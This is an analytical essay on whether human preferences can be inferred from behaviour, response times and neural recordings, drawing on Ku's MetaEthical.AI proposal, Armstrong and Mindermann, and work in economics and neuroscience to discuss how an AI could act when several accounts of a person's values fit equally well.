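Ku could naturally reply that a causal model of the brain contains much more than a policy. *Learning human preferences* considers this reply and distinguishes three kinds of knowledge about an agent. Black-box knowledge covers only its inputs and outputs. White-box knowledge also covers its internal workings. Structured white-box knowledge adds labels that identify which parts are beliefs, which are preferences and which select actions. Simplicity is a good guide for inferring an agent's internal workings from its inputs and outputs, but a poor guide for inferring the labels from those workings.

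For example, suppose researchers find a quantity v in the brain that rises with thirst and the smell of tea, and that raising v artificially makes the person more likely to choose tea. We couldn't learn this from the policy alone. It seems natural to call v the value of tea, but a theorist can also call it the badness of tea and say that the person picks the worst option. Both descriptions match every internal step and every intervention, because they differ only in sign.

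The indifferent and greedy pairs also have internal versions. A theorist can count nearly the whole brain as the action selector and treat the preferences as only a channel for information. This labeling can even be simpler than the reasonable one, because it doesn't require a boundary around the preferences. Or the theorist can count nearly everything as preferences and leave only a small action selector.

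A commenter on the post objects that separating preferences from the rest often makes a description shorter. When two hockey teams switch ends, we can describe the change by giving each team a new goal to attack, without rewriting everything we know about how they skate and pass. This is a good argument, and it should apply to people whose preferences affect many kinds of choice. The reply in the discussion is that the most compact division of an agent probably won't be the one that best separates its preferences, but that it might be, and researchers need to find out. Even if the two divisions coincide, the sign of v is still undetermined.

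### Ku's other criteria as tie-breakers

Compression is only one of Ku's criteria, so coherence, instrumental rationality and ambition might settle what it leaves open.

Coherence can rule out some algorithms. If one candidate has the person believing the kettle is 70% likely to be full and 50% likely not to be, and an equally short one has 70% and 30%, coherence favors the second. It might also exclude the combined description of Ella, which would leave Brown's and Jones's interpretations tied again. But it can't settle whether the tea drinker likes tea, because either attitude can be coherent.

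Instrumental rationality excludes the anti-greedy and reversed pairs, since nobody who chooses rationally keeps picking what they like least. This helps by fixing the sign of v. However, the indifferent and greedy pairs are both flawless by this standard, because someone who values nothing can't choose badly, and neither can someone who values whatever they do. The reasonable pair scores worse than either, because under it the salt was a mistake.

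Ambition counts against the indifferent pair, which explains none of the person's choices by their preferences. The greedy pair seems to explain all of them that way. According to it, the person wanted salt in their tea that afternoon, then wanted to grimace and pour the tea away. Ku's demand for rational higher-order preferences helps only if we have already identified those preferences. Otherwise, a theorist can say that the person also valued having exactly those wants.

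The criteria can also conflict. We avoided choosing a tolerance for errors, but when the criteria conflict we have to choose a penalty, in bits, for each irrational choice an algorithm attributes to the person. Over 1,000 decisions, R is about 28 bits shorter than D. Suppose R attributes five irrational choices to the person and D attributes none. R then wins only if the penalty is less than about 5.5 bits per irrational choice.

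### Finding values or imposing them

Armstrong and Mindermann call a preference for rational algorithms a normative assumption. This is a belief we can't infer from observations about which reward functions are likely, or about what counts as roughly rational. They think people must share many such assumptions, since people often agree about what others want and when they are being irrational.

Ku can reasonably say that some rationality is part of what it means to want something. A state that reliably drove people away from tea wouldn't be a desire for tea, even if a theorist called it one. On this view, describing someone with the reversed pair misuses the word "likes", and excluding that pair imposes nothing on the person.

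This argument justifies requiring a minimum of rationality, but Ku's criteria favor as much as possible. Suppose two algorithms describe a person who smokes every day and says they want to quit. In one, the person prefers smoking to health and says otherwise to please doctors. In the other, the person prefers health but tends to give in when cigarettes are nearby. Both make the smoker rational enough to have preferences. If the algorithms are equally long and fit the brain equally well, a rule that favors the more rational agent selects the one in which the person prefers smoking. Nothing in the smoker's brain supports that choice over the other, so the rule imposes a value here.

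Ku would look to the smoker's own standards for deciding what to value. In the discussion of the 2019 summary, a commenter asks how to identify distortions of value when the same preference may be a bias in one person and a taste in another. Ku answers that distortions are changes in value that the person's higher-order criteria do not govern. This is a good answer once we know those criteria, but the procedure has to find them in the decision algorithm, and the smoker's two algorithms may contain different criteria. The same difficulty affects a suggestion under *25 Min Talk on MetaEthical.AI with Questions from Stuart Armstrong* that an AI should model a person by that person's own standards for what counts as a belief or desire. Those standards may also be unstable. Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that people's judgments of their own values change with the order of the questions,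 and that people disagree about which choices in a well-known puzzle are rational.

A causal model can identify some mistakes without a general presumption of rationality. If different random events at the synapses would nearly always have led to unsalted tea, the salt was probably a slip. This won't work for the smoker, who gives in every time cigarettes are nearby.

For systematic behavior like this, *Learning human preferences* recommends adding explicit assumptions about preferences, such as that they change more slowly than beliefs. This assumption would count against the greedy reading of the salty tea, in which a desire for salt appears and vanishes within a minute. It comes from us, not the brain, but once we have made it, we can measure how quickly a given state changes.

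## When rival algorithms attribute different values

Even with added assumptions of this kind, several algorithms may fit a brain equally well. This is not a problem if they are value-equivalent, differing at most in their utility scales. Suppose one algorithm gives tea a utility of 10, coffee 8 and water 0, and a rival gives them 25, 21 and 5. Each of the rival's utilities is double the first algorithm's plus 5, so both represent the same preferences, just as Celsius and Fahrenheit readings can represent the same temperature.

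Ranking the options in the same order isn't enough for value-equivalence. Utilities of 10, 2 and 0 also put tea first and water last. But a coin toss between tea and water is worth 5 on average, so someone who values coffee at 8 would choose coffee over the toss, while someone who values it at 2 would choose the toss. This difference matters for any AI that acts under uncertainty. Ku's proposal at first used only rankings. In the discussion of *New MetaEthical.AI Summary and Q&A at UC Berkeley*, a commenter asked how the proposal would handle a choice between a middling outcome and a 50% chance of either the best or the worst. Ku agreed that the utility functions should cover lotteries as well as outcomes.

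Some jobs don't require full value-equivalence between algorithms. An AI that only makes drinks can ignore a disagreement between algorithms about how a person wants to spend their savings. Noise leads to more troublesome rival algorithms, because an algorithm has to treat variation in someone's choices either as part of what they value or as a departure from it.

### One choice frequency, four sets of values

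Suppose someone regularly chooses between drinks A and B and picks A 70% of the time, with no visible difference between the occasions. At least four decision algorithms would produce this frequency.

The usual account adds symmetric error to a fixed preference. In the logit model, which is standard in economics, the probability of choosing A is 1/(1 + e^(−d)), where d is how much better A is than B for the person, measured in units of the noise. If the person chooses A with probability 0.7, then d = ln(0.7/0.3) ≈ 0.85. On this account the person prefers A, and every choice of B is a mistake.

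The preference itself might change instead. Perhaps the person prefers A by 1 unit on 70% of occasions and B by 3 units on the other 30%. Then no choice is a mistake. If a host had to serve the same drink every time, B would be better, because its average advantage is 0.3 × 3 = 0.9 units and A's is 0.7 × 1 = 0.7.

A third possibility is that the person likes to randomize. Someone who enjoys not knowing what they will have may want the 70:30 mixture itself, and would then be worse off always having A or always having B.

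The error could also be skewed. Suppose B is better for the person by 0.2, so the true value of A minus B is −0.2. Noise adds 0.6 to this difference with probability 0.7 and subtracts 1.4 with probability 0.3. The noise averages zero, since 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.3 × 1.4. The person acts on a difference of 0.4 on 70% of occasions and −1.6 on the rest, so they pick A 70% of the time although they prefer B.

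The changing tastes also average −0.2 (0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 3), so a theorist could redescribe them as skewed error, with a steady preference for B by 0.2 and noise of +1.2 or −2.8. Both descriptions fit the same numbers but lead to different advice. The person should have whichever drink they want that day if the swings are tastes, but should always have B if the swings are errors.

Economists use the same mathematics for both. In a random utility model, each option's utility has a random part, and the person takes whichever option has the higher utility at the time. *Time Will Tell* (Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer, 2018) lists several interpretations of the random part, including noise in perceiving the options, temporary changes of taste, and differences between members of a population. It also restates the known result that, without assumptions about the noise, choice frequencies reveal no preference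 between any two options. From the 70% we can infer how often the difference in utility favors A, but not the average difference.

In their example of a misleading frequency, a person chooses between a certain payment of 1 and a lottery with a 1-in-20 chance of paying 20. The person values an amount m at m^α, where α sets their appetite for risk and varies between occasions, with all values from 0.4 to 1.4 equally likely. They take the lottery only when α exceeds 1, which is 40% of the time. Yet the lottery's average utility is about 0.05 higher than the payment's, because the lottery is better by a wide margin when α is above 1 and worse by a smaller one, on average, when α is below 1. An economist who assumed symmetric noise would conclude that the person prefers the certain payment.

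That average depends on how we compare utilities between occasions. The formula m^α always gives the certain payment a utility of 1. We could instead divide every utility by 20^α, so that a payment of 20 always has a utility of 1. This wouldn't change what the person prefers on any single occasion, but the certain payment would now have the higher average utility, by about 0.046. We need the same kind of comparison to claim that someone wants B three times as strongly as they usually want A. Two algorithms can be value-equivalent on each separate occasion and still rank the drinks differently overall.

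### What response times add

Response times are one way to compare occasions. People usually decide faster when one option is much better than the other, and the chronometric function is the curve that relates speed to the size of the difference. In *Time is Knowledge*, Benkert, Liu and Netzer (2024) review extensive laboratory evidence for this pattern and some from outside the laboratory, such as the finding that journal editors take longer to decide on papers of borderline quality.

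Alós-Ferrer and colleagues assume that response time always falls as the difference the person acts on grows, and that the same curve applies whichever option is ahead. They then prove that the person prefers A on average, or is at worst indifferent, if

0.7 × F_A(t) ≥ 0.3 × F_B(t) for every time t,

where F_A(t) is the share of A choices that take no longer than t, and F_B(t) is the same for B. In words, however early we stop the clock, A must have won at least as often as B. The A choices made within t are those where the difference exceeded some amount v, and the B choices made within t are those where it fell below −v. If A is at least as common for every v, the positive differences outweigh the negative ones, and the average can't be below zero. The noise must average zero, but the theorem doesn't require it to be symmetric.

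Under the logit account, the condition holds at every speed. About 29% of the person's decisions involve a difference of more than 2 noise units, and these are the fastest ones. A wins 81% of them, more than its overall 70%. Under skewed error the pattern reverses. If a decision takes 1/|v| seconds, where v is now the difference on that occasion, the person takes 2.5 seconds to choose A and 0.625 seconds to choose B. After one second they have made all their B choices and none of their A choices, so the condition fails, and the researcher has a warning against concluding that the person prefers A. (The theorem assumes noise without gaps, but spreading a little probability between the two values would hardly change these figures.)

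The same condition can't establish that the person prefers B, because B would have to lead at every time, including the end, when A accounts for 70% of the choices. So for anyone who picks A 70% of the time, the test either confirms a preference for A or gives no answer.

We also cannot tell which option the person prefers if we know only that the curve slopes downward. With the curve 1/|v|, response times of 2.5 and 0.625 seconds imply differences of 0.4 and −1.6, which average −0.2, so the person prefers B. With the curve 1/v², the same times imply differences of about 0.63 and −1.26, which average +0.06, so the person prefers A. Benkert and colleagues explain that someone who knew the exact curve could recover the whole distribution of differences, while weaker knowledge supports fewer conclusions.

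Alós-Ferrer and colleagues prove that the cautious test recovers every preference correctly if the noise really is symmetric. They prove the same for common drift-diffusion models, in which a person accumulates evidence for two options until one reaches a threshold. Symmetry also allows inferences about unobserved choices. If someone is slow to choose C over A but quick to choose C over B, they probably prefer A to B. This comparison should use a percentile of the response times, set by how often C is chosen, rather than the average. If the person chooses C over A 60% of the time, it is the time within which they have made two-thirds of those C choices (0.4/0.6). If they choose C over B 80% of the time, it is the time within which they have made a quarter of them (0.2/0.8).

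Benkert and colleagues tested the approach on data from an experiment that presented a choice in a neutral version and two slanted versions, each pushing people towards a different option. They assumed that the two slants push an indifferent person equally hard in opposite directions. They used choices and response times from the slanted versions to predict choices in the neutral version, and their predictions were accurate and better than those of earlier methods. Jordan (2025) points out in *A General Framework for Estimating Preferences Using Response Time Data* that even experiments that ignored response times usually have time stamps, so suitable data are often already available.

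People can choose quickly without having a strong preference. Benkert and colleagues discuss a classic example in which people choose between a trip to Paris and the same trip plus one dollar. They quickly take the extra dollar because the choice is easy, not because a dollar matters much. Response times also depend on the procedure used to choose. Mice switch strategies between runs of trials, and a person who similarly chooses by habit on some afternoons may choose quickly without caring much. A smoker may reach for a cigarette faster than for anything they value on reflection. If B is the habitual choice, its short response times would make it look intensely desired.

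Response times also don't distinguish changing tastes from skewed error, since either can produce slow choices of A and fast choices of B. The theorem concerns only the average difference, so it can't be used to determine whether the person should have B on days when they want B.

### Looking for the variation in the brain

Brain recordings might show where the variation comes from. In *The neural computation of inconsistent choice behavior*, Kurtz-David, Persitz and colleagues (2019) scanned 33 people as they each made up to 108 choices. For each choice, participants divided a budget between two accounts whose prices varied, knowing that only one, picked at random, would pay out. Every participant made some choices that contradicted each other. The median participant violated a standard consistency test 59 times, compared with about 4,570 times for simulated participants who chose at random.

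The researchers then scored each choice by how much more consistent the person's choices became without it. The more a choice clashed with the others, the more active the medial prefrontal cortex and the anterior cingulate cortex were. Activity in both regions also rose with the value of the chosen option, while activity in the primary visual cortex showed no link to inconsistency. Kurtz-David and colleagues conclude that much inconsistency comes from variability in how the brain computes value. Their model assumes skewed noise because neural activity is skewed, which makes it harder to assume the symmetric account of the 70%.

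Recordings from single cells are more precise. *Neural mechanisms of economic choices in mice* summarizes work on monkeys choosing between juices, which found that separate groups of cells in the orbitofrontal cortex encode the value of each juice offered, which juice the monkey chose, and the value of the chosen juice. Fluctuations in this activity from trial to trial correlate with variability in the choices, and electrical stimulation can bias or disrupt the choices. *Orbitofrontal cortex contributes to the comparison of values underlying economic choices* adds that the value signals for the offers help cause the choices, although where and how the brain compares the values was still an open question in 2022.

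With such recordings from our drinker, we could check whether the signal for B rises on the days they choose B. If both value signals stay the same, the variation arises later, in comparing the drinks or in acting, and those choices are more plausibly slips. If the signal for B rises, the variation is in the valuation. But we would expect that rise whether the drinker temporarily liked B more or temporarily misjudged how good it is.

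Using these signals to correct the values inferred from choices is also circular. In the monkey studies, researchers inferred the values of the juices from the animals' choices and used those values to interpret the cells' activity. Kurtz-David and colleagues likewise fitted a utility function to each participant's choices. If skewed error distorts someone's choices, it will also distort the values that researchers use to identify the neural signal. Independent evidence for a signal could avoid this problem, for example if the signal predicted how much the person enjoys the drink once they have it.

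### Exploring, learning and slipping

Some of the variation may come from a stable preference about something the algorithm leaves out. Wang and Wilson (2026), in *Separating random and deterministic sources of computational noise in explore-exploit decisions*, give the example of someone who avoids their usual restaurant because an ex-partner has just walked in.

To measure how much of this hidden order there is, Wang and Wilson had 65 people choose between two slot machines. In each game, participants played four times as instructed and then made either one or six free choices. Without telling them, the researchers repeated each set of four instructed plays several minutes later. If our drinker chose at random each time, their choices on two identical occasions would differ with probability 2 × 0.7 × 0.3, or 42%. If the details of the situation fully determined the choice, the two choices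 would never differ. The participants fell between these extremes. What they had seen in the game accounted for at least 14% of the variability in their choices. That leaves at most 86% for chance, and some of that may have hidden causes outside the game.

Participants' choices also varied more when they had six left to make than when they had one, as we would expect if some of the variation is exploration. So a person might choose B just to find out what it is like, rather than by mistake or because they expected to enjoy it more.

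Variation can also enter while people learn what the options are worth. *Adaptive tuning of human learning and choice variability to unexpected uncertainty* (2023) separates noise in learning from randomness in the choices people make using what they have learned. In one of its three conditions, participants chose more variably than in the other two but learned more precisely, so the two kinds of variability can move in opposite directions. The difference matters to anyone trying to help, because noise in learning leaves the person with a wrong estimate that affects later choices until better information corrects it, whereas a random choice is of little use in predicting the next one.

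Most of this work relies on tasks with right answers. *Noise in Cognition*, a 2025 review, describes an experiment in which people combined several unreliable cues to work out which response was correct. Almost all of their departures from ideal performance seemed to arise in combining the cues rather than in seeing them or responding, although a consistent but faulty shortcut could produce much the same results. The researchers could count these departures as errors because they had set the correct answers. We can't do this for our drinker, since we are still trying to find out what the correct answer is.

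### Acting on several candidates

An AI may therefore have to act when several accounts of the person have not been ruled out. Suppose it can always serve A, always serve B or let the person choose. The table below scores these three policies under each account, with 1 for the best and 0 for the worst.

| Account | Always A | Always B | Let the person choose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symmetric error | 1 | 0 | 0.70 |
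| Changing tastes | 0 | 0.22 | 1 |
| Taste for randomizing | 0.82 | 0 | 1 |
| Skewed error | 0 | 1 | 0.30 |
| Average, equal weights | 0.45 | 0.31 | 0.75 |

If the person's tastes change, the original values are 0.7, 0.9 and 1.6, because someone who chooses each time always gets the drink they want more. An AI that rolled a weighted die would match the 70:30 frequency but score only 0.76 on the same scale, because it would often serve the drink the person wanted less that day. If the person has a taste for randomizing, the scores depend on the assumption that the loss grows with the square of the distance from a 70:30 mixture.

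The most cautious rule is to act only on preferences that all the candidates share. It resembles a proposal by the economists Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel, who accept a preference only if a person's choices agree across different ways of presenting the options. In the 70% example, the candidates presumably agree that either drink is better than none, so the AI should offer something. They disagree about every comparison between the three policies, so the AI can't use the rule to choose one. It could naturally fall back on leaving the choice to the person, but that needs a separate justification, such as respect for their autonomy.

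Unanimity is also fragile, because a single candidate like Armstrong and Mindermann's reversed pair, according to which the person hates everything they seem to like, would remove nearly all agreement. Anyone who uses the unanimity rule must first exclude such candidates by some other means.

Averaging across the accounts always gives an answer. With equal weights on the four accounts, the AI should let the person choose. It should switch to always serving A only if it is more than about 62% confident in symmetric error, with the rest of its confidence split equally among the other three. If fast choices of B rule out symmetric error, the averages of the remaining accounts are 0.27 for always A, 0.41 for always B and 0.77 for letting the person choose. Letting the person choose still scores highest, but an AI that had to order in advance for an absent guest, and order the same drink every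 time, would switch from A to B.

The difficulty is that the scores in different rows have no common unit. Multiplying every score in the skewed-error row by ten would not change any preference that this account attributes to the person, but it would give always serving B the highest average of the three policies. Scoring each row from 0 to 1 avoids this only by convention, and it gives a preference of 0.2 for B the same importance as a preference of 0.85 for A. The 70% also can't be used to choose the weights, because all four accounts predict it equally well. The weights must come from other evidence or from assumptions about what people are usually like.

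A third response is to accept that some of the person's values are indeterminate. If no fact about the brain selects one account, it may be neither true nor false that A is better for this person than B, and the AI may serve either. If the person were instead exactly indifferent, adding a biscuit to B would make B the better option. An indeterminate comparison may remain indeterminate even with the biscuit, because under symmetric error A is ahead by 0.85 and the biscuit may be worth only 0.1.

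An AI that treats every indeterminate choice as open can harm the person in stages. It could replace B and a biscuit with A, then replace A with plain B. Each exchange is permissible by itself, but together they lose the person a biscuit, which leaves them worse off on every candidate account that values biscuits. To prevent this, the AI has to keep track of its earlier choices and avoid sequences that are a loss on all the candidate accounts.

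### Ku's simulated continuations

Ku's own procedure aggregates too, but over possible futures of one person rather than over rival accounts of them. Ku had first tried to extract people's standards for deciding directly from the brain, and came to think that the brain is too messy for this. The final version simulates all the possible continuations of a person, meaning the ways in which their mind might develop, and combines the resulting utility functions with a social welfare function, as if the continuations were members of a society. Three weights determine how much each continuation counts:

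- its likelihood
- the optimality of what it prescribes, judged by the person's own higher-order criteria
- its agential identity, Ku's term for the absence of distortion.

Distortions are changes in value that the higher-order criteria don't govern, and Ku expects them to include the effects of noise, bias and mere association. The weight for agential identity is needed because a simulation has to put the person in particular circumstances, which also affect them. Without this weight, the procedure might output the values of a very different person they could have become.

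Suppose our drinker has ten equally likely continuations. Seven want A more, by 1 unit, and three want B more, by 3 units. For simplicity, assume the three weights multiply and all ten continuations are equally optimal. If random neural events produced the wish for B, those three continuations might get a weight of 0.1 for agential identity. B's total would be 3 × 3 × 0.1 = 0.9, against 7 for A, so the AI would serve A. But if the person, by their own standards, approves of following the mood of the day, the wish for B is not a distortion and gets full weight, so B wins by 9 to 7. A utility function that took the mood into account would do better still, by recommending whichever drink suits the day. Ku's earlier version used only rankings, so a majority vote among the continuations would choose A by seven to three, however strong the feelings for B were.

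The continuations' utility functions are different under the other accounts. With symmetric error all ten prefer A, and with skewed error all ten prefer B by 0.2, because a slip in choosing doesn't change the underlying preference. With a taste for randomizing, all ten prefer the mixture. Simulating more futures therefore doesn't help the procedure determine which of the four algorithms the brain runs, since each algorithm gives it a different set of utility functions to combine.

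A commenter pointed out that the social welfare function's result also depends on how we divide up the outcomes, because treating two outcomes as one changes the distances between rankings. Ku's initial version takes this division as given.

The commenter who objected that one person's bias may be another's taste also argued that a person's distortions are much of what makes them unique. Ku doesn't want to make everyone alike, and expects people's higher-order criteria to overlap because of their shared evolutionary history but still differ in subtle ways. Ku adds that even a universal standard could preserve individuality if it took each person's present state into account.

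That answer protects a person's existing tastes better than tastes they might acquire. Suppose someone loves coffee because its smell reminds them of their grandmother's kitchen. If they already love it when the simulation begins, that love is part of the identity the procedure preserves. If the same love develops during the simulation, it is a change caused by mere association, and the continuation that has it counts for less. Whether the love is treated as a value or a distortion would then depend on when the simulation started.

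Some changes also have both kinds of cause. Our drinker might try a third drink, C, because of a random fluctuation, love it, and conclude on reflection that, by their own standards, they have good reason to keep drinking it. In half of their continuations, the fluctuation may never happen, and they go on preferring A or B without having tried C. Under Ku's definition, the new taste is a distortion if we trace it to the fluctuation, but a legitimate change if we trace it to the reflection.
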